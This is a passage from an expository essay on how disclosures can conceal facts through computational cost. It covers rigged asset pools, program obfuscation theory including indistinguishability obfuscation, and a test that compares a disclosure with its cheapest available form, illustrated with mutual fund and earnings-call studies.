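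None of this shows that banks used such clusters before the 2008 financial crisis. Arora and colleagues expect their theory to be hard to test on past data because there is no public record of the trades. They also assume that every buyer can see the composition of every pool, which was not true of the actual market, and a bank does not need a hard graph problem to fool buyers who cannot see the pools.

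### A graph that leaves little room for rigging

Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposes that sellers use a prescribed graph. Checking an arbitrary graph for dense clusters may be infeasible, but mathematicians can construct particular graphs and prove that they have none. A regulator could require one of these, or a seller could adopt one to attract buyers. Buyers would then only have to compare the seller's graph with the prescribed one. The seller would still decide where each asset goes, but that choice would make little difference to the products' value.

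Zuckerman uses graphs called unique-neighbour expanders. Suppose there are 50 lemons and each asset goes into 20 products, so 1,000 lines connect lemons to products. In a suitable graph, for any 50 assets, at least 900 products contain exactly one of them. Wherever the seller puts the lemons, at least 900 of their lines lead to products with a single lemon, so at most 100 lines can contribute to a cluster. If a good asset is worth 0.5 more than a lemon, moving the lemons can change the total value of the slices that buyers hold by at most 50. For an arbitrary graph, the limit is 500.

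This separates the loss from lemons into an unavoidable part, which remains when an honest seller places them at random, and a part caused by dishonest placement, which the graph limits. Simpler methods offer weaker protection. For instance, if a formula based on the current time determined the pools, a seller could compute them for many different times and keep the most profitable result.

The proof is less useful at practical sizes. Zuckerman gives a formula for graphs that people know how to construct, but with a million assets, a million products and each asset in 100 products, its guarantee improves on the trivial limit only if there is a single lemon, which does the same damage wherever it is placed. Most random graphs are much better expanders, but certifying this for a particular graph appears to be hard, which is the original problem. Zuckerman has shown that a prescribed graph can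 work in principle, but a regulator would need better constructions before requiring one.

### When silence about a conclusion is concealment

Buyers cannot tell from either the honest or the rigged graph whether the bank cheated. Whether the bank is concealing anything also depends on what it knows.

A bank that planted a cluster knows where it is without searching. It could list the products and lemon classes involved, and buyers could check the list by counting lines in the graph. If the bank owes buyers this information and stays silent, it is concealing the conclusion. The bank may reply that buyers had the same graph, but that defence assumes logical omniscience, meaning that buyers know everything that follows from what they know.

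A sender that hasn't computed the conclusion, however, hides nothing it knows by disclosing only the premises. Suppose a hospital publishes anonymous patient records, and years later a statistician finds 13 measurements that together predict a drug's side effect. The hospital had all the premises but hadn't drawn the conclusion. In the notation above, K_S φ was true but X_S φ was not.

A seller can still be at fault for not having worked something out. If the seller's engineer could check the alloy in an afternoon, while each of 10,000 buyers would need a week, the seller's silence could leave them doing more than 190 years of work in total. A seller who never thought to check has been careless, perhaps badly so, but calling this concealment would make it harder to identify sellers who knew.

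The difficult case is a seller who suspects the answer and tells the engineer not to check. Algorithmic knowledge can't distinguish this from an innocent failure to compute, because X_S φ is false in both cases. Halpern and Pass's formula is more helpful because the value it gives is never negative, since a decision-maker can always ignore what she learns and run the program she would have run anyway. A seller who turns down a free and private answer about its own product must therefore have a reason outside the decision, most likely that knowing the answer would create a duty to disclose it.

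This suggests asking whether the seller would have done the calculation if it could have kept the result private. If so, its ignorance should count as a way of concealing the conclusion. The evidence might include an instruction to the engineer, or a routine check that the seller skipped only for this product. Showing that the seller skipped it to keep buyers ignorant also requires an account of intent, which causal definitions of deception are meant to provide.

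These cases can be hard to tell apart. Buchsbaum and colleagues cite reports that some Fiat diesel engines switched off their emission controls after 22 minutes of driving, while the German emissions test lasts 20 minutes. If the company had printed both numbers in the manual, an engineer who chose 22 minutes because of the test would have known what followed from them, but one who only ever ran the official test might not have. Buchsbaum and colleagues accept that people can tailor a product to a test without malice, because they come to define quality by the test. For software, they propose that buyers run tests through secure computation, which hides the test from sellers and the software from buyers. Buyers then get a conclusion about quality that doesn't depend on what the seller chose to find out.

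### Is there a limit to the conclusions a sender must state?

Any set of premises has infinitely many consequences. For example, "the product is unsafe" implies "the product is unsafe or today is Tuesday", and so on. No one could fulfil a duty to state every consequence. Such a duty would also discourage disclosure, because each additional fact disclosed would add more conclusions to state.

The value of computational information limits which conclusions a sender should have to disclose. A conclusion is worth nothing to a receiver if she can easily draw it herself, or if it wouldn't change what she does. That excludes almost all of the infinite list, including the statement about Tuesday. A reasonable duty would cover only conclusions that the sender has computed or deliberately avoided computing, that a receiver with the reference budget could not reach, and that would make a real difference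 to her decision.

Even useful conclusions take effort to read. Halpern and Pass describe a receiver who gets a series of signals about a yes-or-no fact and pays a small cost for each one she reads. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, a correct final guess earns 1, and reading a signal costs 0.03. If she decides in advance how many to read and follows the majority, she does best with three:

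| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Payoff after reading costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.69, slightly less than with three |
| 7 | 87% | 0.66 |

She therefore ignores everything after the third signal. If a seller states a hundred true conclusions and puts the important one eightieth, the buyer will miss it, as she would in a long contract. The duty has to cover the order of the conclusions as well as their content, with the ones that matter most to the decision first.

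The sender also has to know which decisions receivers face. A regulator can partly solve this by specifying questions in advance, such as whether a product is safe at its stated working temperature. Buyers can add their own questions, and a seller who has been asked directly can't claim that the answer seemed irrelevant. But buyers can only ask questions they think of. Ann, for example, had never thought to sort wars by type of government.

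## What program obfuscation can and cannot hide

A buyer can run a program, not just read it as she would a contract, so a seller who wants a published program to stay useful can't simply encrypt it. Program obfuscation is the cryptographic task of rewriting a program so that it works as before but its code reveals little. The code still determines everything the program does, so the seller can hide any of that behaviour only through extraction cost.

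Suppose the seller publishes a program that takes a working temperature and returns "safe" or "unsafe". The result changes at the temperature where the alloy turns brittle, which the seller wants to hide from competitors. If the program accepts 1,024 temperatures, a competitor can find the threshold in ten runs by repeatedly halving the range. No obfuscation can prevent this, because the obfuscated program has to return the same results.

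Suppose a program releases a confidential report to anyone who enters the right password, which is 100 binary digits long. There are far too many possible passwords for anyone to try them all. But someone who has the code may not need to guess, because they could find the password there if a careless programmer had written it in. A good obfuscator would make reading the code no more useful than guessing passwords.

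### The virtual black box

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, turned this aim into a definition with three requirements. The rewritten program must compute the same function as the original. It may be larger and slower, but only by a polynomial factor. It must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an efficient reader can compute from the code, she could also compute just by running the program.

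Let O(P) be the rewritten form of a program P, and let A be any efficient procedure that reads O(P) and outputs 1 or 0. There must be another efficient procedure S that can only submit inputs to P and see the outputs, such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

S is a simulator like the one in semantic security. The definition limits A to a one-bit output because it would be impossible to meet if A could output a whole program. A could then copy out the working code it was given, which S often can't reproduce because it can only run the original.

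An obfuscator that met this definition would be very useful. Barak and colleagues imagine that Alice has found a fast way to factor large numbers. With the obfuscator, she could sell Bob a program that uses her method for some lesser task without revealing the method. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had a similar idea in 1976, before anyone had published a public-key cipher. They suggested scrambling the code of an ordinary encryption program that contains the secret key, so that anyone could encrypt messages but only the key's owner could decrypt them.

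Ordinary experience makes the idea plausible, since most programmers have struggled to understand code that nobody tried to scramble.

### Why no general method exists

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet this definition for every program. Their proof starts with two programs that share a hidden input α and a secret β, both random strings of k binary digits. Program C returns the secret only on the hidden input:

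C(x) = β if x = α, and a string of zeros otherwise

Program D takes another program Q as its input and tests whether Q does the same thing:

D(Q) = 1 if Q(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

D stops the test after a fixed number of steps, in case Q never finishes. The proof also needs a program Z that returns zeros on every input.

Suppose someone receives scrambled code for either C and D or Z and D, and wants to know which pair she has. She can find out without understanding the code, by running D with the other program's code as input. However thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled C, the scrambled C still returns β on α, so D outputs 1. If she has Z instead, D outputs 0, unless β is all zeros.

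Someone who can only submit inputs can't do this, because she has no code for C to send to D. She would have to guess α, or write a program that happens to return β on α. With k = 100, a million attempts would succeed with a probability below one in 10²⁴.

| What she has | C and D | Z and D |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled code | D outputs 1 | D outputs 0 |
| Queries only | sees zeros | sees zeros |

The code therefore lets her compute something that queries don't, which violates the definition for any obfuscator O.

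To extend the result to a single program, Barak and colleagues join C and D into one program that behaves like C when a switch is set to 0 and like D when it is set to 1. A reader splits the scrambled program into its two modes and runs one on the other.

This doesn't work directly for circuits, which are programs laid out as fixed networks of logic gates. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, and the scrambled program may be too long to fit into its own input. Barak and colleagues solve this by changing D so that it takes C one gate at a time. The new D gives out the digits of α in encrypted form. It also accepts two encrypted digits and a logical operation, and returns the encrypted result. A reader with C's code can therefore use D to run C on α without seeing α. She then gives the encrypted output to D, which releases α if the output decrypts to β. Someone without C's code can't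 learn α, no matter how many encrypted digits she requests.

The encryption requires one-way functions, which nobody has proved to exist. But an efficient obfuscator for circuits could be used to build one, so the proof rules out efficient obfuscators without relying on an unproved assumption.

Barak and colleagues also built programs that reveal much more. Anyone with any working version of such a program can quickly reconstruct its full original source code, but someone who can only query the program can't distinguish one particular bit of that code from a coin toss. Even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time could not protect these programs.

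### Contrived programs and natural ones

One objection is that nobody writes programs like D. Even Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and their proof leaves open whether an obfuscator could protect most programs that people want to protect.

Obfuscation can hide the secrets in some useful programs. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) describes a method that Ben Lynn, Manoj Prabhakaran and Amit Sahai proposed for password checks. The program stores R(p), where p is the password and R is a function that behaves like a random one. When someone enters x, the program computes R(x) and accepts if the result equals R(p). Someone who reads the code sees R(p) but can use it only to test guesses, which they could already do by running the program.

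The same approach can protect C on its own. C's secret is exposed only when a reader also has D, which gives her something to do with C's code besides run it. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai considered readers who have other information related to the program, as real readers often do, and found that a larger and more natural class of programs then becomes impossible to obfuscate. Anyone who claims that code conceals a fact therefore has to specify what else the reader has, just as anyone who claims that a ciphertext is secret has to specify who has the key.

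The result also matters to regulators. For some programs, scrambled code reveals more than any feasible amount of testing. The theorem covers only specially built programs, but it shows that an agency with access to a product's software may be able to learn more than one that can only test the product.

### Hiding which program the author wrote

Barak and colleagues suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It applies to pairs of circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and give the same output on every input. For every efficient test T,

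|Pr[T(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[T(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

For example, the seller's temperature program could compare each temperature with a threshold, or it could look up the answer in a table. If the seller pads the shorter version to the length of the longer one and then obfuscates either one, nobody can feasibly tell which version the seller started from. A competitor can still find the threshold by running the program ten times.

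The impossibility proof doesn't apply to indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Any working version of Barak and colleagues' program exposes its secret, but iO allows this because it only requires that obfuscated versions of equivalent programs look alike.

Indistinguishability obfuscation offers an odd guarantee, since it doesn't identify anything that stays secret. A very slow obfuscator could search through all circuits in order of size and publish the first one equivalent to the original. It would publish the same circuit for any two equivalent programs, which satisfies the definition perfectly. But the smallest version of a program may be the easiest one to understand.

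For years, nobody knew how to build an efficient version on trustworthy foundations. Cryptographers proposed many candidates, but each relied on a new assumption designed for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of these. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that relies only on problems with a long history of study. They assume that four tasks are hard:

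- In certain paired algebraic groups, given gˣ and gʸ, to tell gˣʸ from a random element.
- To tell linear equations with a small error in every equation from random ones.
- To tell linear equations from random ones when only a few contain errors, which can be of any size.
- To tell the output of a very simple pseudorandom generator from coin tosses. Each bit of the output depends on only a fixed number of bits of the seed.

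Without errors, anyone could solve the equations with school algebra, but the errors make all known methods slow. The proof assumes that each task stays hard even for attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial.

Earlier work had reduced the problem to building a pseudorandom generator with a partly public seed. Its output must be a quadratic function of the private part, which is a strict limit. Jain and colleagues took an ordinary generator and published its seed under a mask made from the equations with few errors. Because the errors are sparse, a short private correction is enough to undo their effects, and the calculation stays quadratic.

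A large quantum computer would break the assumption about groups. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates meant to resist quantum attackers, including one from 2025 that relies partly on a newly proposed problem. The current choice is between older assumptions that fail against quantum computers and newer ones that fewer people have tried to break.

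### What it costs to run

None of these constructions is close to practical use. In *Diamond iO* (2025, last revised June 2026), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park still describe iO as "far from practical". In many earlier schemes, the obfuscated program had to run an encryption algorithm again for each bit of its input. Their scheme replaces this step with matrix multiplication, which they estimate is at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times as fast. The whole process is still slow because of another step, decryption.

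Suegami belongs to Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation team that has tried to turn the theory into working code. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Four input bits allow only 16 possible inputs, so a user could list everything the program does in a short table.

Those figures come from an incomplete implementation. Suegami (2025) explains in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* that the software encrypted a key inside the circuit rather than the whole circuit, and that its security settings might be too optimistic. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of 2026. With 64 bits there are about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so nobody could learn the program's behaviour by trying them all.

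The team's scheme also relies on newer assumptions about noisy equations. One of these is called evasive LWE, and researchers have found attacks on some versions of it. Suegami argues that changes to the construction can prevent the recent attacks.

Theorists have made more progress on program size. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Jain, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a large class of useful programs, the obfuscated version can be less than twice as long as the original. It also shows how to obfuscate only a program's secret part, so that a large public part adds nothing to the length. This version of the guarantee covers only pairs of programs whose equivalence has a proof in a particular weak system of arithmetic. The results concern how length grows, so a program that is short by this standard can still take impossibly long to run.

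Obfuscation may come to need much less computation. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), the cryptographer Chris Peikert noted that computing on encrypted data had become many orders of magnitude more efficient in about a decade, and he expected something similar for obfuscation. For now, though, a seller who wants to hide something in a program will use methods that need less computation but have no proof of security.

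### The least revealing form of a program

Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a more intuitive goal, which they called best-possible obfuscation. The published program must leak no more than any other program of similar size that does the same thing. Formally, for every efficient procedure L that tries to learn something from the published code, there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for all equivalent circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size, no efficient test can distinguish

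L(O(C₁)) from S(C₂)

Whatever a reader learns from the obfuscated form of C₁, she could therefore have learned from C₂, however its author wrote it.

The password program shows why this is useful. Suppose a careless programmer writes the password into the code, then pads the program to the length of the safer version, which stores R(p). If a best-possible obfuscator were then applied, a reader could learn nothing from the result that she couldn't learn from the safer version, even if the programmer didn't know that version existed.

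Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that for efficient obfuscators, best-possible obfuscation and iO are equivalent. To show that iO implies best-possible obfuscation, let the simulator obfuscate C₂ and run L on the result. If O satisfies iO, no efficient test can tell O(C₁) from O(C₂), so none can tell L(O(C₁)) from L(O(C₂)), and O is therefore best-possible.

For the other direction, let L be a procedure that copies out the code. If O is best-possible, O(C₁) and O(C₂) are each indistinguishable from S(C₂), and therefore from each other, as iO requires.

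The first argument requires an efficient O because the simulator has to run it. The slow obfuscator that searches for the smallest circuit satisfies iO, but nobody has shown that it is best-possible. An ordinary reader with some other version of the program might be unable to find the smallest circuit, so she could learn something new if it were published.

A "best-possible" obfuscator may hide very little. Goldwasser and Rothblum give an example that uses ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that test the digits of an input in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and a simple program can find it from any reasonably small diagram for the same function. An obfuscator that has to publish a diagram can therefore do no better than publish the smallest one. If the diagram checks a password, a reader can find the password even in this smallest diagram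 by following the only path that leads to "accept".

The comparison also depends on how large the other programs may be. Larger programs have more room to hide things, so comparing the published form with them sets a stricter standard. Barak and colleagues point out that with no limit on length, a full table of inputs and outputs would count as a virtual black box. That table would have about a million rows for a program with 20 input bits and about 10³⁰ for the 100-bit password.

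Goldwasser and Rothblum also considered a stronger version of the guarantee, in which no test could tell the two results apart, even with unlimited computing time. They proved that achieving this for quite simple formulas would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems that most theorists believe are distinct. General-purpose obfuscation therefore almost certainly must depend on limits to what receivers can compute.

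### Having the code without knowing what it does

The safest conclusion from this work is that code can't hide anything a user can learn by running the program. Barak and colleagues note that a program is trivially obfuscatable if a user can work out its complete behaviour from a feasible number of queries. She could write her own version from the answers, so publishing that version would tell her nothing new. How much she can learn this way depends on how many inputs she can test. She could test sixteen by hand in a few minutes, but she could never test 2⁶⁴ that way.

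A buyer can have every line of a program without knowing some important fact about it. Suppose a seller's safety program answers correctly until someone enters a hidden password, after which it always answers "safe". If the program stores R(p) instead of the password p itself, the code determines the password, but nobody can feasibly extract it. By the definition of concealment by cost, the seller has concealed the password while publishing the whole program. A buyer might still notice the password check and refuse to use the program.

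Many programs are hard to analyse even though nobody intended them to be. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, and no known efficient procedure can decide whether two arbitrary circuits always give the same output. Buyers may also be unable to check some property of a long and complicated safety program written by an honest programmer. As with the banks' graphs, the difficulty of analysing a program isn't enough to show that its author was dishonest.

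A more promising test was whether the sender had an easier presentation available. Best-possible obfuscation involves the opposite comparison, with the least revealing form of a program rather than the most readable one. But iO makes the test harder to apply. Suppose one seller starts with a clear program and another starts with a tangled but equivalent one. If they pad their programs to the same length and obfuscate them, no efficient reader can tell from the published code which seller had the clear version. The reader may see that both used an obfuscator, so each must have had an unobfuscated original, but an investigator would need the seller's own files to find out whether that original was any easier to read.

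## Comparing a disclosure with the cheapest form available

The cheapest-form test compares what a sender sent with what else the sender could have sent, and it does so by subtraction. Let C(M) be the extraction cost of a fact when the sender uses presentation M. Let A be the set of presentations, including M, that have the same content and that the sender could have produced at reasonable expense. Then

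excess(M) = C(M) − min{C(M′) : M′ in A}

A disclosure is obfuscation if it takes much longer to decode than the easiest form available, and honest complexity if this excess is near zero. The seller's long contract takes up to a week to decode and a plain sentence takes seconds to read, so the excess can be about a week. A mathematical proof may also take a week to follow, but the excess is zero if its author had no easier proof to publish.

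Making a disclosure harder to decode than necessary harms only receivers who could have decoded the easier form. Suppose a sender chooses a form that takes a year to decode when another would have taken a month. The choice makes no difference to a buyer with an hour, who learns nothing from either form. It harms a regulator with six months, who could have decoded the one-month form but can't finish the one that takes a year.

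### Content, receiver and expense

The subtraction means little without a definition of "the same content." "This product is unsafe" is much quicker to read than the contract, but it leaves out the price and the delivery terms. A fair alternative has to keep every fact a receiver might want without making any of them much harder to find.

A sender can usually do this by adding to the document. The seller could keep the whole contract and add a line to its first page: "This product is unsafe at its working temperature. See Schedule D, page 140, the appendix note and page 12." A buyer could then confirm the danger in a few minutes, and a reader who just wanted the delivery terms would lose only a few seconds.

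This mostly answers the objection that simpler forms lose content, at least for a fact that fits in a sentence. The objection is stronger when simplifying replaces exact terms with vaguer ones. In *Information Flow and Market Efficiency*, Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking (2025) studied 137,144 earnings conference calls, in which a company's managers present quarterly results and take questions from financial analysts. They counted how often managers' answers used terms from a finance glossary of more than 8,500 entries. After calls with more jargon, investors traded more and the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower, which suggests that fewer traders were at an informational disadvantage. Managers used less jargon after the US Plain Writing Act of 2010, and the market became less efficient on these measures.

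The Act requires federal agencies to write plainly but doesn't apply to companies, so its influence on what managers say in a call is indirect. Many other things also changed around 2010. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the plainest wording has the same content as the original disclosure.

The people on these calls are mostly professionals, and the form they can decode fastest may be a bad one for everyone else. Suppose a technical report takes an expert ten minutes and a lay reader five hours, while a plain version takes the expert half an hour and the lay reader one hour. The technical version has an excess of four hours for lay readers, and the plain version has an excess of 20 minutes for experts. Publishing both leaves no one with an excess. If the sender can publish only one, someone has to decide whom the disclosure is for before the test can be applied.

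"Reasonable expense" also needs a limit. If an engineer could write the extra line in an hour, the expense is clearly reasonable. More generally, an expense could count as reasonable if it is less than the total value of the effort it saves receivers, up to a cap that depends on the sender's means. Without the cap, a small firm with millions of readers might have to spend more than it owns.

A sender might try to keep the excess at zero by never learning of a simpler form. This would work if A contained only the presentations the sender already had in mind, but not if A also contains those the sender could have found at reasonable expense. If a company forbids its lawyers to draft a summary, the summary still belongs to A because the lawyers could have written it, and no one has to prove why the company gave the order.

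### A hidden group of 20

A graph makes the role of the sender's knowledge clearer. Suppose a sender creates 1,000 nodes and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to link them. The sender then picks 20 nodes and links every pair among them, forming what computer scientists call a clique. The fact to disclose is that the graph contains a 20-node clique.

The sender can list the 20 members. They form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and a reader can confirm the fact by checking that the graph links all 190. Such a group would almost never arise by chance, because the largest group of mutually linked nodes in a random graph of this size usually has about 15 members.

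If the sender publishes only the graph, the reader has to search. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 nodes, too many for any computer to test one by one. A better method starts with linked pairs, adds one node at a time, and abandons a group as soon as a link is missing. It examines about 280 billion groups, which takes about three days at a million groups a second and less than five minutes at a billion. The excess is thousands of years for a reader with a pencil but a few minutes for one with a fast computer and the right program.

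Larger graphs are harder to search. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, note that despite decades of research, no known polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect a planted group much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. They base a public-key cipher on the difficulty of this problem and a second assumption about noisy equations. They also cite a proof that finding a planted group is essentially as hard as detecting one, so asking only whether a group is there would not make a reader's task much easier.

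Even so, the search is easier than breaking a good cipher. *The planted tensor problem over finite fields* (2026) calls it an "inconvenient issue" for cryptographers that known methods can solve the standard problem in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. This is possible because groups that form by chance in a random graph with n nodes rarely have more than about 2 log₂ n members, so a reader can look for any group slightly larger than that, however large the planted one is.

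Suppose the sender wants to show that a graph contains no group of 20. Listing the members of a group proves that it exists, but nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every graph without such a group, and most theorists suspect that no such certificate exists.

Some graphs do have a certificate. If the sender can colour the nodes with 19 colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour, there can be no group of 20, because its members are all linked to each other and would each need a different colour. A reader can check the colouring by looking at every link once. But this method won't work for the random graph. Nodes that share a colour must all be unlinked, and random linking rarely leaves more than about 15 nodes mutually unlinked, so the sender would need more than 60 colours, which is too many to rule out a group of 20.

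| What the sender knows | Cheapest form that includes the evidence | Reader's work |
|---|---|---|
| The members of a group of 20 | A list of the members | 190 checks |
| A colouring that rules out any such group | The colouring | One check per link |
| That a full search found no such group | The graph and the search program | The whole search |

A sender with good news may therefore have no easily decoded way to prove it. The honest bank from the securities example could say in one sentence that it didn't rig its graph, but a dishonest bank could say the same. If buyers need evidence, that sentence isn't an alternative presentation of the same content, because it only makes the claim. A judge who ignored this would conclude that the honest bank's unreadable graph had a huge excess over the one-sentence version.

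### Results that are cheap to check

Cryptographers have found a way to give readers evidence of a long computation without making them repeat it. The method is called a succinct proof. Joe Kilian described an interactive version in 1992, and Silvio Micali soon turned it into a single message that anyone can check. If a sender has searched the 1,000-node graph and found no group of 20, the method works roughly like this:

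1. The sender runs the search and records every step.
2. The sender rewrites the record in a redundant code that spreads the effect of any false step across the whole text.
3. The sender reduces the coded record to a short fingerprint with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. The sender hashes each block of the record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string is left.
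4. The reader names a few random places in the coded record. The sender reveals the blocks there, along with the intermediate hashes that connect them to the fingerprint.
5. The reader checks that the blocks match the fingerprint and are consistent with each other and with the graph.

The fingerprint stops the sender from changing the record after learning which blocks the reader wants. The redundant code makes a few checks enough. In an ordinary record of 280 billion steps, a reader who checked 100 at random would almost certainly miss a single false step. With the code, if each round of checks exposes a false record at least half the time, a false record would pass 40 rounds less than once in a trillion attempts. If the coded record has a trillion blocks, connecting each revealed block to the fingerprint takes about 40 hashes. In Micali's version, the sender computes which blocks to reveal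 from the fingerprint, so the reader needn't take part.

The guarantee holds only if the sender's computing power is limited, because a sender with enough could find two records with the same fingerprint and fake a proof. To write a real proof, the sender must first do the search, and writing the proof usually takes many times more computing than the search. This is practical for 1,000 nodes but not for the bank, whose search no computer could finish.

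The bank would do better to give evidence of how it made the graph. It could publish its list of assets and a program that assigns them to pools at random, then take the program's random input from a public lottery drawn afterwards. Buyers could run the program and compare the result with the bank's graph. They still couldn't search for dense clusters, but they would know that the bank couldn't have planted one.

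A succinct proof also doesn't explain the result it proves. Suppose the seller attaches one to the long contract, showing that a standard checking program returned "unsafe" when run on the clauses. A buyer can verify the proof almost at once, and that may be enough for her to decide against buying. But if she wants to know whether a different supplier's alloy would solve the problem, she has to go back to the contract. The extra line on the first page would have directed her to the right clauses. She also has to trust that the program tests for what she cares about, and reading the program to check could take longer than reading the contract.

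The same disclosure can therefore have no excess for the question of whether a product is safe but a large excess for the question of why. The excess also depends on the date. As succinct proofs become easier to produce, more senders can provide them, so a disclosure that was as clear as anyone could have made it in 1990 may have a large excess today.

### Why an outsider can't compute the excess

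A buyer or a court usually sees only the presentation the sender chose. To compute its excess decoding effort, they would have to find the alternative that is easiest to decode.

Even the simplest version of this problem, deciding whether the sender could have used a shorter text, has no general solution. No program can compute the length of every text's shortest description, which is called the text's Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all texts in order and print the first one whose shortest description is more than a million bits long. The second program might be only 50,000 bits long, including its copy of the first. But it would itself be a description of that text, so the text's shortest description could not be more than a million bits long, which is a contradiction.

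A text that looks random may still have a shorter form. This is very unlikely if the text was produced by coin tosses, since Finzi and colleagues give the standard bound that the chance of being able to shorten a random string by c or more bits is less than 1 in 2ᶜ. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. But a sender who wants a needlessly complex text doesn't have to generate it randomly, so the bound may not apply.

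Length is also only a proxy for extraction cost. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a reader who wants the billionth digit may find it faster in a long table. If an outsider limits both the length of the alternatives and the time the receiver may spend on each, a computer can in principle find the cheapest form by trying them all. But there are about 10³⁰ alternatives of just 100 bits, so the outsider needs a shortcut.

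Results in cryptography suggest that no efficient test can reliably detect needless complexity. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random strings. Suppose two senders each publish a table of a million bits. The first tossed a coin for every bit and had no shorter form to offer. The second expanded a 128-bit seed and could have published the seed with a few lines of code. A reliable test for needless complexity would have to pass the first table and flag the second, so an efficient one would distinguish random strings from pseudorandom ones, which is a contradiction. To a reader with limited time, the second table looks almost as patternless as the first, by the earlier theorem on time-bounded entropy.

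This applies even to programs that nobody designed as tests. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that uses random numbers. If the program ran measurably slower with a generator's output than with real coin tosses, timing it would be enough to tell them apart, and the generator would be broken.

An outsider can still succeed with a particular document. An editor who cuts a 200-page contract to two pages without losing content has shown that the original was longer than necessary, but a failed attempt shows very little. As with the hidden group, a single example can prove that the excess exists, and there is no comparably short way to prove that it doesn't.

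### What the sender had to hand

An investigator can avoid searching for a simpler form by checking whether the sender already had one. If the publisher of the pseudorandom table kept the seed in a file, the investigator doesn't need to test the table for randomness. For a contract, the evidence could be a one-page summary for the board or an early draft that a lawyer later made longer. Documents like these show that a form easier to decode existed, that the sender knew about it, and that producing it took only reasonable effort, since the sender had already done so.

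Such files are less likely to exist if the seller was merely careless. A careless seller can still produce a contract with a large excess, and this counts as obfuscation because the definition used here doesn't require intent. That definition seems right if the remedy is to make the seller rewrite the contract, but a large excess alone doesn't show that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

Carelessness leaves a different pattern from deliberate concealment. A seller who can't write clearly should make good news about as hard to find as bad news. If free delivery is in bold on the first page and the danger is spread over four clauses far apart, the seller knew how to be clear. This evidence isn't conclusive, because bad news can be harder to explain, but an investigator can collect it from the published document alone.

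A disclosure can also be compared with those of other senders who disclose the same content. In *Obfuscation in Mutual Funds*, deHaan, Song and colleagues (2020) looked at 38 US funds that track the S&P 500 share index and are almost identical before fees. In 2019 a Schwab fund returned 31.46% and a Deutsche fund 31.47%, but Schwab charged 0.02% while Deutsche charged as much as 5.06% to an investor who left after a year. Schwab stated its fund's goal in 14 words, and Deutsche used 60.

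Deutsche's 46 extra words do explain that the fund treats dividends as incidental. But investors probably didn't need that many more words to learn this, and Deutsche could probably have written Schwab's sentence instead.

deHaan and colleagues found that funds with higher fees had more complex documents, most clearly in the section explaining the fees. In that section, a one-standard-deviation increase in their measures of difficult writing was associated with fees 0.28 to 0.45 percentage points higher. The pattern was weaker for whole prospectuses, where neither total length nor sentence length was significantly related to fees. To minimize differences in content, they also compared passages that should be nearly the same for every fund, such as the warning that share prices can fall. High-fee funds had longer versions of this warning and were more likely to repeat it word for word in the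 summary.

They couldn't rule out that lazy managers neglected both costs and prose. They think this is less likely, partly because a complicated fund probably takes more effort to run than a simple one. They also note that managers may have copied a profitable style from competitors without understanding why it worked.

The cheapest-form test holds content fixed, so a sender can get around it by making the content complicated first. Deutsche's fund had five share classes with different fees, while Schwab's had one. If the content includes all five sets of fees, much of the extra length in Deutsche's disclosure is needed to explain them honestly, but Deutsche chose to have five classes.

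In this sample, even the cheapest class of a high-fee fund cost 0.56% a year on average, while the most expensive class of a low-fee fund cost 0.16%. Funds say that multiple classes serve different investors, but with this gap in fees it is hard to see which investors the extra classes served. When a sender designs both the product and the disclosure, a judge should probably count simpler products among the alternatives.

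### Separating information from obfuscation in earnings calls

Most companies have no closely similar company to compare them with. In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) used the language of analysts asking questions on earnings calls as a benchmark. These analysts are discussing the same business at the same time as the managers, and they want to draw information out, so their language should show roughly how complex the discussion needs to be.

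Bushee and colleagues measured complexity with the Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with more than two syllables)

A speaker who averages 20 words a sentence, with 15% long words, scores 14. They then separated the part of a manager's score that the business seems to require from the rest. *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, a 2019 follow-up by Julie Huang and Brian Bushee, gives the regression:

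Fog(manager) = β₀ + β₁ × Fog(analysts) + business complexity terms + e

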